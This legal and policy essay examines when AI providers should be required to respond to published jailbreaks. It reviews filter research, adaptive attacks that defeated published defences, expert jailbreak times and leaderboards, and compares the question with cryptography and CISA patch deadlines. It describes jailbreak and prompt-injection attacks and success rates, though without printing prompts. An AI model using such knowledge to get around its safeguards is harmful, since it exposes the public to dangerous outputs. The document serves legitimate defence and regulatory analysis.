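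Researchers still need protection from the companies they test. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examined the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether someone with a valid account breaks the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. Four courts read the statute broadly and held that they do, while three read it narrowly and required the person to bypass a technical barrier. The paper concluded that merely sending a model misleading inputs was unlikely to be an offence under either reading, but that copying a model through repeated queries might be one under the broader reading.

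That conclusion depended on terms of use that did not forbid such inputs, but today's terms often do. The risk under the statute has still fallen. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court adopted the narrower reading, as the paper had predicted, but left open whether a contract alone can limit access. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. Neither development prevents a provider from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

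Under Measure 3.5, signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing or for publishing their results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats, and must follow the disclosure procedure. The promise covers only independent outside evaluators of models with systemic risk, so it may not protect a student who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary paid account.

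*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that providers run disclosure programmes that shield good-faith researchers from legal action and cover more than conventional security bugs. It also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system would help most with attack classes, because a researcher who has tested two models may not know which others are vulnerable.

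A shared system also gives thieves a valuable target. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses a similar danger by letting the national team that receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances. The European Union's (2026) detailed rules on such delays mention flaws that the team learned of through coordinated disclosure. A reporting system for jailbreaks could likewise alert all providers at once that a serious attack exists, and give the working details only to those that need them for tests.

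### Prompt but useless responses

One objection is that a provider could meet every deadline without protecting anyone. Suppose a provider blocks the exact prompts printed in the paper three days after it is published. The success rate of those prompts falls from 80% to zero, but reworded prompts of the same class still succeed 75% of the time. The provider would have a record of a quick and apparently effective response.

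The retest exposes this trick only if the rules require new prompts and testers who know how the fix works. The law should therefore specify the quality of the test, even if it leaves the choice of defence to the provider. An authority could repeat a sample of the tests, which takes less effort than assessing every filter on the market.

A harder version of the objection concerns a provider that tests honestly, finds a serious weakness and records that it accepts the risk. A duty only to follow a process does not solve this problem, because the provider has completed every step. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses it by also requiring a minimum result. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, manufacturers must measure risk against the level of security the law requires, whatever their own tolerance for risk. If they cannot reduce the risk enough, they may have to change the product's design,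 functions or purpose. Someone must still decide how much risk is too much, so part of the dispute about the state of the art remains, but it is narrower because the parties have test results to argue about.

### Provider B's missing response

Under the invented time limits, provider B should have reproduced the attack by day 5, rated it by day 7 and, if the rating was serious, restricted the model by day 8. It did none of this, so it was below the baseline within the first week, before any filter existed. The German monitoring duty sets a less exact date but leads to the same result, because a provider that follows research in its field would have found the paper long before day 120.

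The Cyber Resilience Act adds little to help the victims, because any reports it requires would come after the injury and could protect only later victims. If the attacker used provider B's phone app and provider B learned of the attack on day 120, it would owe an early warning by day 121 and a fuller notification by day 123. If it then installed a filter on day 130, the final report would be due by day 144. If the attacker used a browser and the service supported no covered product, provider B would owe none of these reports.

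An injured person who sues over the missing response also has to prove that a proper response would have prevented the harm. This is easy if any sensible provider would have switched off the function that the attacker used. It is harder if provider B could properly have rated the attack as minor or chosen a measure that the attacker would have got around. A court could ease the problem by making provider B prove what its tests would have shown, since there are no results because provider B didn't run them.

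Provider A does better under this view than under the strict reading of product liability. By day 80, five days after the adaptive attack appeared, it has to reproduce the attack, and it has two more days to rate it. If it has reproduced the attack by then, it has met its duty so far, even without a better filter. It would fail that duty on day 83 if it had rated the attack as serious and left the model unrestricted.

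## Whether there is a defence for the law to require: evidence from jailbreak research

Provider A's two-week filter is hypothetical, and much of the legal argument depends on whether real providers can build anything like it. If nobody can stop a new attack class, the alternative-design test protects providers almost completely, and a regulator applying the availability criterion has no defence to list. The research since 2025 is mixed. A few companies run filters that skilled attackers need many hours to beat, but most of the published defences that researchers have retested failed against attacks designed to beat them.

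### Filters that outside testers struggled to beat

The best-documented defence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one filter on the user's input and another on the model's answer. The developers write rules in ordinary language for what the model may and may not discuss, and a language model uses these rules to generate training examples for the filters. The output filter rates the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off midway.

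Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, some extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

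That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a second one and tested it automatically on jailbreaks it had not seen in training. The attack success rate fell from about 86% without the filters to under 5% with them. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and added 23.7% to computing costs. A claimant citing this paper in 2025 would have had only automated tests as evidence for the version whose refusals and computing costs were tolerable, because the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the version that was impractical to sell.

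The successor largely closes this gap. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two classes of attack that got past the 2025 design. They responded by having the filter evaluate each answer together with the question that prompted it. To save money, they run a very cheap check on the model's internal signals for every request and send only the suspicious requests, about 5.5%, to a full filter.

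| | 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 2026 production design |
|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 4 | None |
| Real requests refused | 0.073% | 0.05% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the 2026 design. The evidence that it costs less than the old design is stronger than the evidence that it resists attacks better. If the two designs were equally resistant, testers would find about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Paid testers may also miss weaknesses. They found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

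Even so, the real filter's figures compare well with those invented for Provider A. Provider A's filter wrongly refused 0.5% of harmless requests, ten times the real filter's total refusal rate, and added 10% to computing costs. If the 2025 overhead of 23.7% is the right starting point, the new design adds less than 1%. A large provider would now find it hard to argue that good filters are too expensive.

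Neither paper measures how fast a provider can respond to a new attack. In 2024 researchers proposed a quick remedy in which a provider collects a few examples of a new jailbreak, has a language model write many variants, and trains a filter on them. Sharma and colleagues soon included machine-written variants of known jailbreaks in their filters' ordinary training. But Cunningham and colleagues dealt with the two new attack classes by changing what the filter looks at, which is a bigger job than adding examples. A two-week fix is therefore more plausible for a variant of a known attack than for a new class.

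Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, so the judgement deserves some weight, but it doesn't give a court a number of days for making the fix.

### Published defences that failed against adaptive attacks

The main evidence against trusting new defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

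Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on its user's instructions when it reads text from an untrusted source. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, which adds an optimised safety instruction, two automated methods succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while the fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

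The 12 defences may still be useful despite these results. The team gave its attackers ample computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. It also tested each defence alone, although providers would normally combine them. Several of the defences address prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, rather than a user's own jailbreak. The law also generally requires appropriate protection, not an unbeatable defence.

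However, the paper strongly supports the engineers' distrust of a maker's own test results. A low success rate for known attacks, like provider A's 5%, is very weak evidence of how well a defence will work once attackers adapt to it.

Finding adaptive attacks is also becoming easier to automate. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, published a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such searches send the target model many queries. Nasr and colleagues note that one older method makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or about 256,000, to optimise a single short piece of text. A provider that monitors accounts has a good chance of noticing that much traffic, unless the attacker spreads it over many accounts or practises on a copy of the model.

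### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its own specialists take to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) appears to describe the same comparison, giving a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, attributes such gains to engineering investment. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, so providers can't expect the problem to disappear as models become more capable.

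The extra protection also covers only some harms. Davies reports that experts needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. Companies have put most of their effort into preventing the dangers they fear most, and someone harmed by ordinary fraud or a leaked record may have had much weaker protection.

The most recent figure, from May 2026, is about six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took that long to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The earlier seven-hour result involved a different subject and probably a different model, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards have weakened. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which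 audits federal programmes for Congress, ran covert tests on the four chatbots that spring. Each produced a feasible plan for a serious attack in less than 12 hours.

The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. A legal rule that required a model to withstand all expert attackers would therefore ban every model on the market. A delay of several hours still helps because it stops impulsive and unskilled users and gives the provider time to notice a persistent attacker. But the delay comes from the work of finding an attack. Once someone publishes a working method, the next user can skip most of that work until the provider responds.

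### The same test on four companies' models

A court deciding whether a safer design existed would want to compare competing products under the same test. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran such a test for FAR.AI in July 2026. They tested the leading models of four companies against 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by an expert. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields covering weapons and cyberattacks.

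| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating the price of an attack. The summary *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that every weakness belonged to a known attack class for which a defence already existed. If that is right, the weaker providers cannot argue that nobody knew how to do better.

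FAR.AI turned the findings into a Minimal Standard, which requires robustness only against accessible attacks that several developers already resist with publicly described methods. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails it certainly lacks state-of-the-art security. They use "state of the art" in an engineering sense, but a court would have to apply the definition in the relevant statute. Under the Code of Practice's glossary, for instance, methods that several providers already use look more like "best practice", which is a lower level than "state of the art".

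The test is less severe than it looks because it left out attacks that adjust themselves to the model's responses, including the automated technique of February 2026. The clean results for Claude and GPT therefore do not show that a defence against that technique has since been developed. In a sample checked by people, the automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. Neither error is large enough to explain a difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

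Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic had its filters in a commercial product in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced multilayered defences that July. In the example case, a company with no filters on day 0 could hardly build a comparable system by day 14, but it should already have had some defences. A court can reasonably expect a provider to update an existing system within weeks.

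Providers can also repair a model's defences in one field and neglect them in another. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

All these models have newer versions, and some of the newest independent results use another measure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon.

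Such numbers are less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly, as in the example case. At 1% per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

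Real attempts are not independent, as Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026 illustrates. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. They averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, and if everyone had made that many independent attempts with a 2.8% chance of success, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did. Many participants probably gave up early, but skill must also matter, and a person who finds a working method can reuse it. An average success rate is therefore lower than an expert can achieve and higher than most people can.

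A headline success rate can also obscure the number of attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports success rates of 90% to 100% in early British government tests, in which testers repeated each attack five times. If one success in five was enough, a 90% rate would correspond to only 37% per attempt.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Some count any answer that is not a refusal, while others require useful, detailed instructions. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues conclude that differences in prompts, attacks, models and judges make published success rates hard to compare. The language models they used as judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

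Two results from 2026 show how widely measurements of jailbreaks can differ. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with downloadable weights and found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are also downloadable. The first result averages many attacks, including some that rarely work, across many models and subjects, while the second shows what an attacker can achieve with an effective method. Both results are valid, so opposing experts in a lawsuit could each rely on a different one.

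An attack may also have a low success rate because the model refuses too much. Three of the larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those models may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the altered requests or rejected anything that looked like a jailbreak, harmless or not. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests whether models refuse harmful requests under common attacks and still answer harmless ones.

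A court should therefore give little weight to an attack success rate on its own. To compare two products, testers need to use the same harmful requests, the same number of attempts and the same method of judging whether an attack succeeded. They also need to measure how often each product refuses harmless requests. The attackers should know how each defence works, because using the same list of attacks on both products could favour a provider that trained against that list.

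### What makes an attack class new

Several of the legal views treat the publication of a new attack class as a turning point, so somebody has to decide when a class is new. A jailbreak's wording is a poor guide to whether it belongs to a new class. Timm and colleagues built their jailbreaks from 67 basic techniques, which can form more than 100 million combinations, too many to count each one as a new class.

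Maple and colleagues offer a better starting point. Their classification lists 17 mechanisms, in eight categories, by which jailbreaks get past safeguards, and assigns each attack to the one that contributes most. An attack that fits none of the 17 would be a candidate for a new class. But the scheme covers only single text messages, so an attack spread over a long conversation or hidden in an image could seem new only because nobody has classified that kind yet.

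A legal test should also depend on whether the attack defeats existing defences. An attack class would count as new if it both works for a different reason from the known classes and has differently worded examples that still get past a defence that stops those classes. The second condition can be tested in a few days. The two classes that Cunningham and colleagues reported clearly meet it, since they got past filters that had stopped more than 95% of earlier jailbreaks in automated tests.

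Combinations of old techniques would usually fail this test, however effective they are. The expert's combinations produced many more universal jailbreaks than the random ones, but Timm and colleagues found that both succeeded in the same places, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates. The expert was exploiting known weaknesses more efficiently, and a provider that had left them unfixed could not call the result unforeseeable.

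The automated technique of February 2026 is harder to classify because it finds jailbreaks rather than being one, and the jailbreaks it finds may all work for familiar reasons. A provider that learns of it should still retest its model, since weaknesses that once took an expert weeks to find may now take a machine much less time.

Severity is therefore a better trigger than novelty for a duty to respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has proposed a system for grading the severity of jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system rates a jailbreak by how much dangerous capability it gives the user, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. Under this trigger, an old attack that suddenly became easy to use could require an urgent response. Novelty would still matter for the development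 risk defence. Because the companies that would have to respond wrote the grading system, a regulator should not leave the grading entirely to them.

A rule limited to new attacks would miss some of the worst failures, as FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked on it without any change, so the developer had released the new model with the old weakness still in it.

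### Hosted models and released weights

Every defence that worked well in these tests protected a hosted model, where the provider can update its filters for every user at once. Maple and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally patch a model whose weights are public.

According to Davies, models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. Part of the difference is that they lack the filters placed around hosted models. Anyone who runs a model at home can also intervene in how it produces its answers, in ways that a hosted service does not allow. Timm and colleagues, for example, used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their test.

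DeepSeek publishes the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and also sells access to the model on its own computers. It could quickly add a filter to that service, and its inability to recall the downloaded copies does not justify leaving the service unfiltered. A court should therefore examine each way of supplying a model separately.

For the downloaded copies, the developer has to rely mainly on refusal training and tests before release. A business that runs a copy for its customers can still add filters, so a defence may be available to that business but no longer to the developer.

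### Defences that a court or regulator could call available

By December 2026, a court could fairly call layered filters available to a large provider that hosts its model, at least for requests about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Two companies have used such filters in commercial products since 2025. Cunningham and colleagues showed in January 2026 that they can cost very little, and outsiders compared four companies' models under one test that July. A judge would now have much less reason to consider the costs uncertain than in 2025. Smaller companies have a better excuse, because Anthropic published its general method but withheld some details for security reasons, and a company without its own specialists may have to buy a filter or use a model that already has one.

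Regular testing against known attack classes is the easiest measure to call available. It applies to both hosted and released models, and the published techniques require few resources to try. A provider that had run a modest test would have learned that an old public jailbreak still worked on its new model.

A paper reporting an attack success rate near zero is not enough to show that a defence is available. Instructions that tell the model to be careful are particularly weak, given how well Nasr and colleagues' attacks worked against them. Providers may still use such instructions as an easy-to-add extra layer, but should not rely on them alone where serious harm is possible. Account monitoring deserves more confidence, but none of these tests measured how many attackers it stops.

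The strength of the case against provider B therefore depends on what the jailbreak on day 120 extracted. If it extracted instructions for a weapon, the claimant could point to filters that real competitors use and outsiders have tested. For the leaked customer data, the claimant would have much less to cite, because the filters with the best test results look for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make nerve gas, rather than personal details such as a customer's address. Until someone tests filters on leaks of that kind, the claimant would have better support for arguing that provider B should have kept the records out of the model's reach.

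## How long legal baselines have taken to follow published attacks: cryptography and software flaws

No court or regulator has a record of how long AI providers normally take to respond to a new class of attack, but such records exist for cryptography and ordinary software. Researchers have published attacks on both for decades, and each time somebody has had to decide when the old technology became unacceptable. In cryptography this has usually taken more than ten years, while American federal agencies now have three days to fix the worst software flaws.

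### Three cryptographic standards and their retirement

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and the company that issues the certificate signs only its fingerprint. If someone can produce two certificates with the same fingerprint (a collision), the signature on the harmless one is also valid for the forged one, and the forger can impersonate a bank's website. The TLS protocol encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and its version 1.0 dates from 1999.

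| | MD5 in certificates | SHA-1 in certificates | TLS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published weakness | May 1993 | February 2005 | 2002 |
| First practical attack | August 2004 | February 2017 | September 2011 |
| Official deprecation | March 2011 | March 2006 | March 2021 |
| Binding cut-off | February 2014 (Windows) | January 2017 (Chrome) | June 2018 (payment card standard) |
| Weakness to practical attack | 11 years 3 months | 12 years | about 9 years |
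| Weakness to cut-off | 20 years 9 months | 11 years 11 months | about 16 years |
| Practical attack to cut-off | 9 years 6 months | cut-off came 1 month earlier | 6 years 9 months |

Some of these dates are open to argument. The MD5 weakness of 1993 concerned only one component of the function, and hardly anyone would have abandoned MD5 because of it. The practical attack of 2004 produced only a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. Researchers first used a collision to forge a certificate that browsers accepted in December 2008, and counting from then shortens the last interval to just over five years. The cut-offs also differ in scope. The payment card standard bound only companies that handle card data, and the main browsers kept accepting TLS 1.0 until 2020.

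The date of official deprecation is a poor guide to when a rule starts to bind. Only 13 months after the first attack on the full SHA-1 function, the US standards agency NIST told federal agencies to stop using it for signatures as soon as practical, but Chrome accepted SHA-1 certificates for almost 11 more years. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, deprecated TLS 1.0 nearly three years after the card industry's deadline for dropping it. In the example case, official guidance on day 400 is about as fast as NIST's guidance on SHA-1. A binding standard on day 900 would be much faster than any of the three cut-offs.

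### What finally moved each rule

A demonstration prompted the move away from MD5. In *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008), Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues described using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them vouch for any website. The company whose signature they had exploited stopped using MD5 within hours. It could have done so at any time since an MD5 collision was published in 2004, because SHA-1 was already available and switching cost little. In March 2011 the IETF published Turner and Chen's *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*, which called MD5 unacceptable for digital signatures.

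Even then, many computers accepted old MD5 certificates. In 2012, investigators found that the spy program Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass as Microsoft software. Microsoft released an update that rejected most MD5 certificates in August 2013 and began installing it automatically in February 2014.

SHA-1 is the only case where the rule came before the practical attack. Wang, Yin and Yu showed in *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (2005) that a collision would take fewer than 2⁶⁹ operations, about 2,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ expected from its design. Nobody could carry out that many at the time. NIST wanted federal agencies to switch from SHA-1 by the end of 2010 and later gave them until the end of 2013. Commercial websites had a reason to wait, because switching early could lose them visitors with old software.

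A common deadline solved that problem. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that it would stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates in 2017, and in October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set rules, banned issuing new ones from 1 January 2016. Some members then proposed allowing new certificates for another year. In October 2015 Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin estimated that a collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, and the proposal's supporters withdrew it. This theoretical work mattered mainly because it protected a date the industry had already agreed on. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first real collision in February 2017.

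TLS 1.1 fixed the weakness in TLS 1.0 in 2006, but few people hurried to adopt the new version. In September 2011 Duong and Rizzo showed they could recover a login cookie from an encrypted connection, but browser makers found a small change that blunted the attack without abandoning the protocol. The change protected users and also removed most of the pressure to migrate. A jailbreak filter could have the same effect if a provider used it to put off a more lasting repair.

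### The postponed deadline for payment cards

Through contracts, card companies impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard on banks, which impose it on merchants. In October 2014 Google researchers published an attack on SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS. Six months later the council that maintains the standard ruled that SSL and "early TLS" no longer counted as strong encryption, and gave companies until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on them.

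In December 2015 the council moved the date to 30 June 2018, which extended the period from 14 months to 38. Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, said the migration had proved technically simple but had caused business problems, and that the council did not want merchants to turn customers away. Shops cannot make customers replace their old phones, so the council had a reason to wait even though the better protocol had existed for nine years.

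Under the postponement, payment processors still had to offer a newer version of TLS by June 2016, and new systems could not rely on the old versions. A company with an existing system needed a written plan that described how it would limit the risk in the meantime and when it would finish migrating. Payment terminals could keep using the old versions beyond 2018 if their operators could show that the known attacks did not work on them.

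A merchant that met these conditions honoured its contract, but a court could still find it negligent. The tugboat owners of 1928 lost their case even though they had followed the custom of their trade. A provider that relied on an industry deadline for jailbreak defences would face the same difficulty, particularly if companies that benefited from a postponement had helped to decide on it.

### The catalogue of exploited flaws

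The American government set much shorter deadlines for software flaws. In November 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *BOD 22-01*, a directive that created a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Civilian federal agencies had to repair each listed flaw within two weeks, or within six months if its identification number was assigned before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods in cases of grave risk and granted no waivers. An agency that could not repair a system in time had to take it off the network.

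CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only if the flaw has an identification number, reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack, and a clear remedy. Publication and a working laboratory demonstration are therefore not enough. CISA justified requiring evidence of a real attack by pointing out that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. When it learns of an attack using a flaw that meets the conditions, it updates the catalogue within 24 hours.

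Under the third condition, CISA lists a flaw only if it has a patch or other suitable mitigation. According to Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, this is because a warning is of little use to defenders who can't act on it. If the manufacturer has no patch, CISA's staff press it to produce one and may advise the public in other ways. A similar catalogue for jailbreaks would therefore set no deadline for a class of jailbreaks that nobody could stop, even if everyone knew attackers were using it.

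### Whether deadlines made repairs faster

Goldstein and colleagues report CISA's own figures from 2023, in which the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% in the federal agencies bound by the directive. It fell by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to follow the directive. The difference suggests that a binding deadline achieves more than a published list, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline, so the obligation to report their progress may explain much of their improvement.

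A study by the security company Bitsight, reported in The Record's *KEV list vulnerabilities patched significantly faster*, found that organisations repaired flaws on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list 3.5 times as fast as other flaws. Attackers were already using every flaw on the list, yet the median repair time was still 174 days, which implies about 600 days for other flaws.

More recent data show organisations falling behind. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports from a survey of 13,000 organisations that they had fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably leaves out flaws that nobody finished repairing, so the typical delay is probably longer. The data predate the surge in flaws found by AI, so the surge cannot explain the decline, though it has probably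 made matters worse since. The workload had already grown, as the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes, and the median organisation in the same report faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than the year before.

These figures would be a weak justification for an AI provider's delay. Most of the delay they measure arises because thousands of organisations each have to install a patch that someone else wrote, often on systems they cannot easily interrupt, whereas a provider that hosts its own model has to install its filter only once.

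### The new directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 directive, BOD 22-01, with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which also revokes an older directive on internet-facing systems (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). One reason CISA (2026) gives is that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. The catalogue remains, but exploitation is now only one of four factors for prioritizing patches. The others are whether untrusted people can reach the system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control of the software or all the information on the system.

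CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the deadlines for all 16 combinations, which fit into eight rows:

| Other factors present | Known to be exploited | Not known to be exploited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Total control only | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Exposed only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Automatable only | 14 days | 60 days |
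| Automatable, total control | 3 days and a forensic check | 60 days |
| Exposed, automatable | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, total control | 3 days and a forensic check | 14 days |
| All three | 3 days and a forensic check | 3 days |

The rule in the last row breaks with the old approach by setting a three-day deadline for sufficiently dangerous flaws even before anyone has been attacked. Agencies may leave many other flaws alone until they next rebuild the system. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. There are no results yet because the new deadlines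 apply only from 7 December 2026.

They will soon affect private companies too. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for use by the US government, made matching rules mandatory from the same day and will revoke the certification of companies that do not follow them after 7 March 2027. It had planned to introduce the rules in June 2027 but brought them forward because of the directive.

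Two of the programme's rules would suit jailbreaks well. Companies must assume, unless they have evidence otherwise, that attackers can automate an attack. A company is also excused from the deadline for fully repairing a flaw if it reduces the danger in some other way, such as by making the flaw unreachable from the internet. Jailbreak defences seldom do more than reduce the danger, so companies would find it nearly impossible to comply with a rule that didn't count partial measures.

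The directive does not cover jailbreaks, but its method can be applied to provider B. Anyone can reach a hosted chatbot, and a published attack is usually easy to automate. Most jailbreaks give the attacker limited influence over what the model does, so the deadline would be 14 days if no misuse is known and 3 days once it is. If the period started when provider A's filter appeared on day 14, provider B would have had until day 28. If the attack gave access to all the customer records the system held, the deadline would have been day 17. Under the 2021 directive, provider B would have had no deadline before the injury on day 120.

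### Exploitation as the trigger, tested on the figures for 2026

By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws.

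These numbers are a strong argument against giving every published flaw a short deadline. Organisations that complete a quarter of the repairs on a list of exploited flaws could not cope with 71 times as many, and the effort would take staff away from the flaws that attackers use. The people who write the patches are also overloaded. In November, Infosecurity Magazine described VulnCheck's critical review of the public ledger where Anthropic records flaws found by its AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were recent and the ledger may lag behind, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. The Center for Internet Security adds that such backlogs have forced some programmes that receive reports of flaws to close, including one run by the maintainers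 of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

Waiting for exploitation before requiring a repair often adds little delay, because attackers who use a flaw at all tend to start early. According to CISA's figures from 2021, of the flaws that attackers ever used, 42% were in use by the day of disclosure, half within two days, and three quarters within 28 days. For the 42%, a rule based on exploitation would start on the same day as one based on publication. For the remaining flaws, an earlier repair might have protected the first victims. If the old proportions still hold, attackers will wait more than four weeks before using about 350 of this year's 1,400 flaws.

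The argument is much weaker for jailbreaks. Nobody has measured what share of published attack classes people misuse, but it is likely far above 1.4%. Many software flaws affect obscure products or require special conditions, whereas a jailbreak class often works on chatbots that millions of people use, and anyone with a working prompt only has to paste it.

CISA also hears about attacks on software from security firms, researchers, victims and foreign governments, while misuse of a hosted model shows up mainly in the provider's own records. So a rule triggered by exploitation would depend on the company it is meant to bind, as the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty does. A provider has to deal with far fewer serious classes of attack than the 100,000 flaws that make selection necessary for software, and it can test each one with little effort. The new directive's combination of exposure,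 automation and possible harm is therefore a better template for jailbreaks than the catalogue that preceded it.

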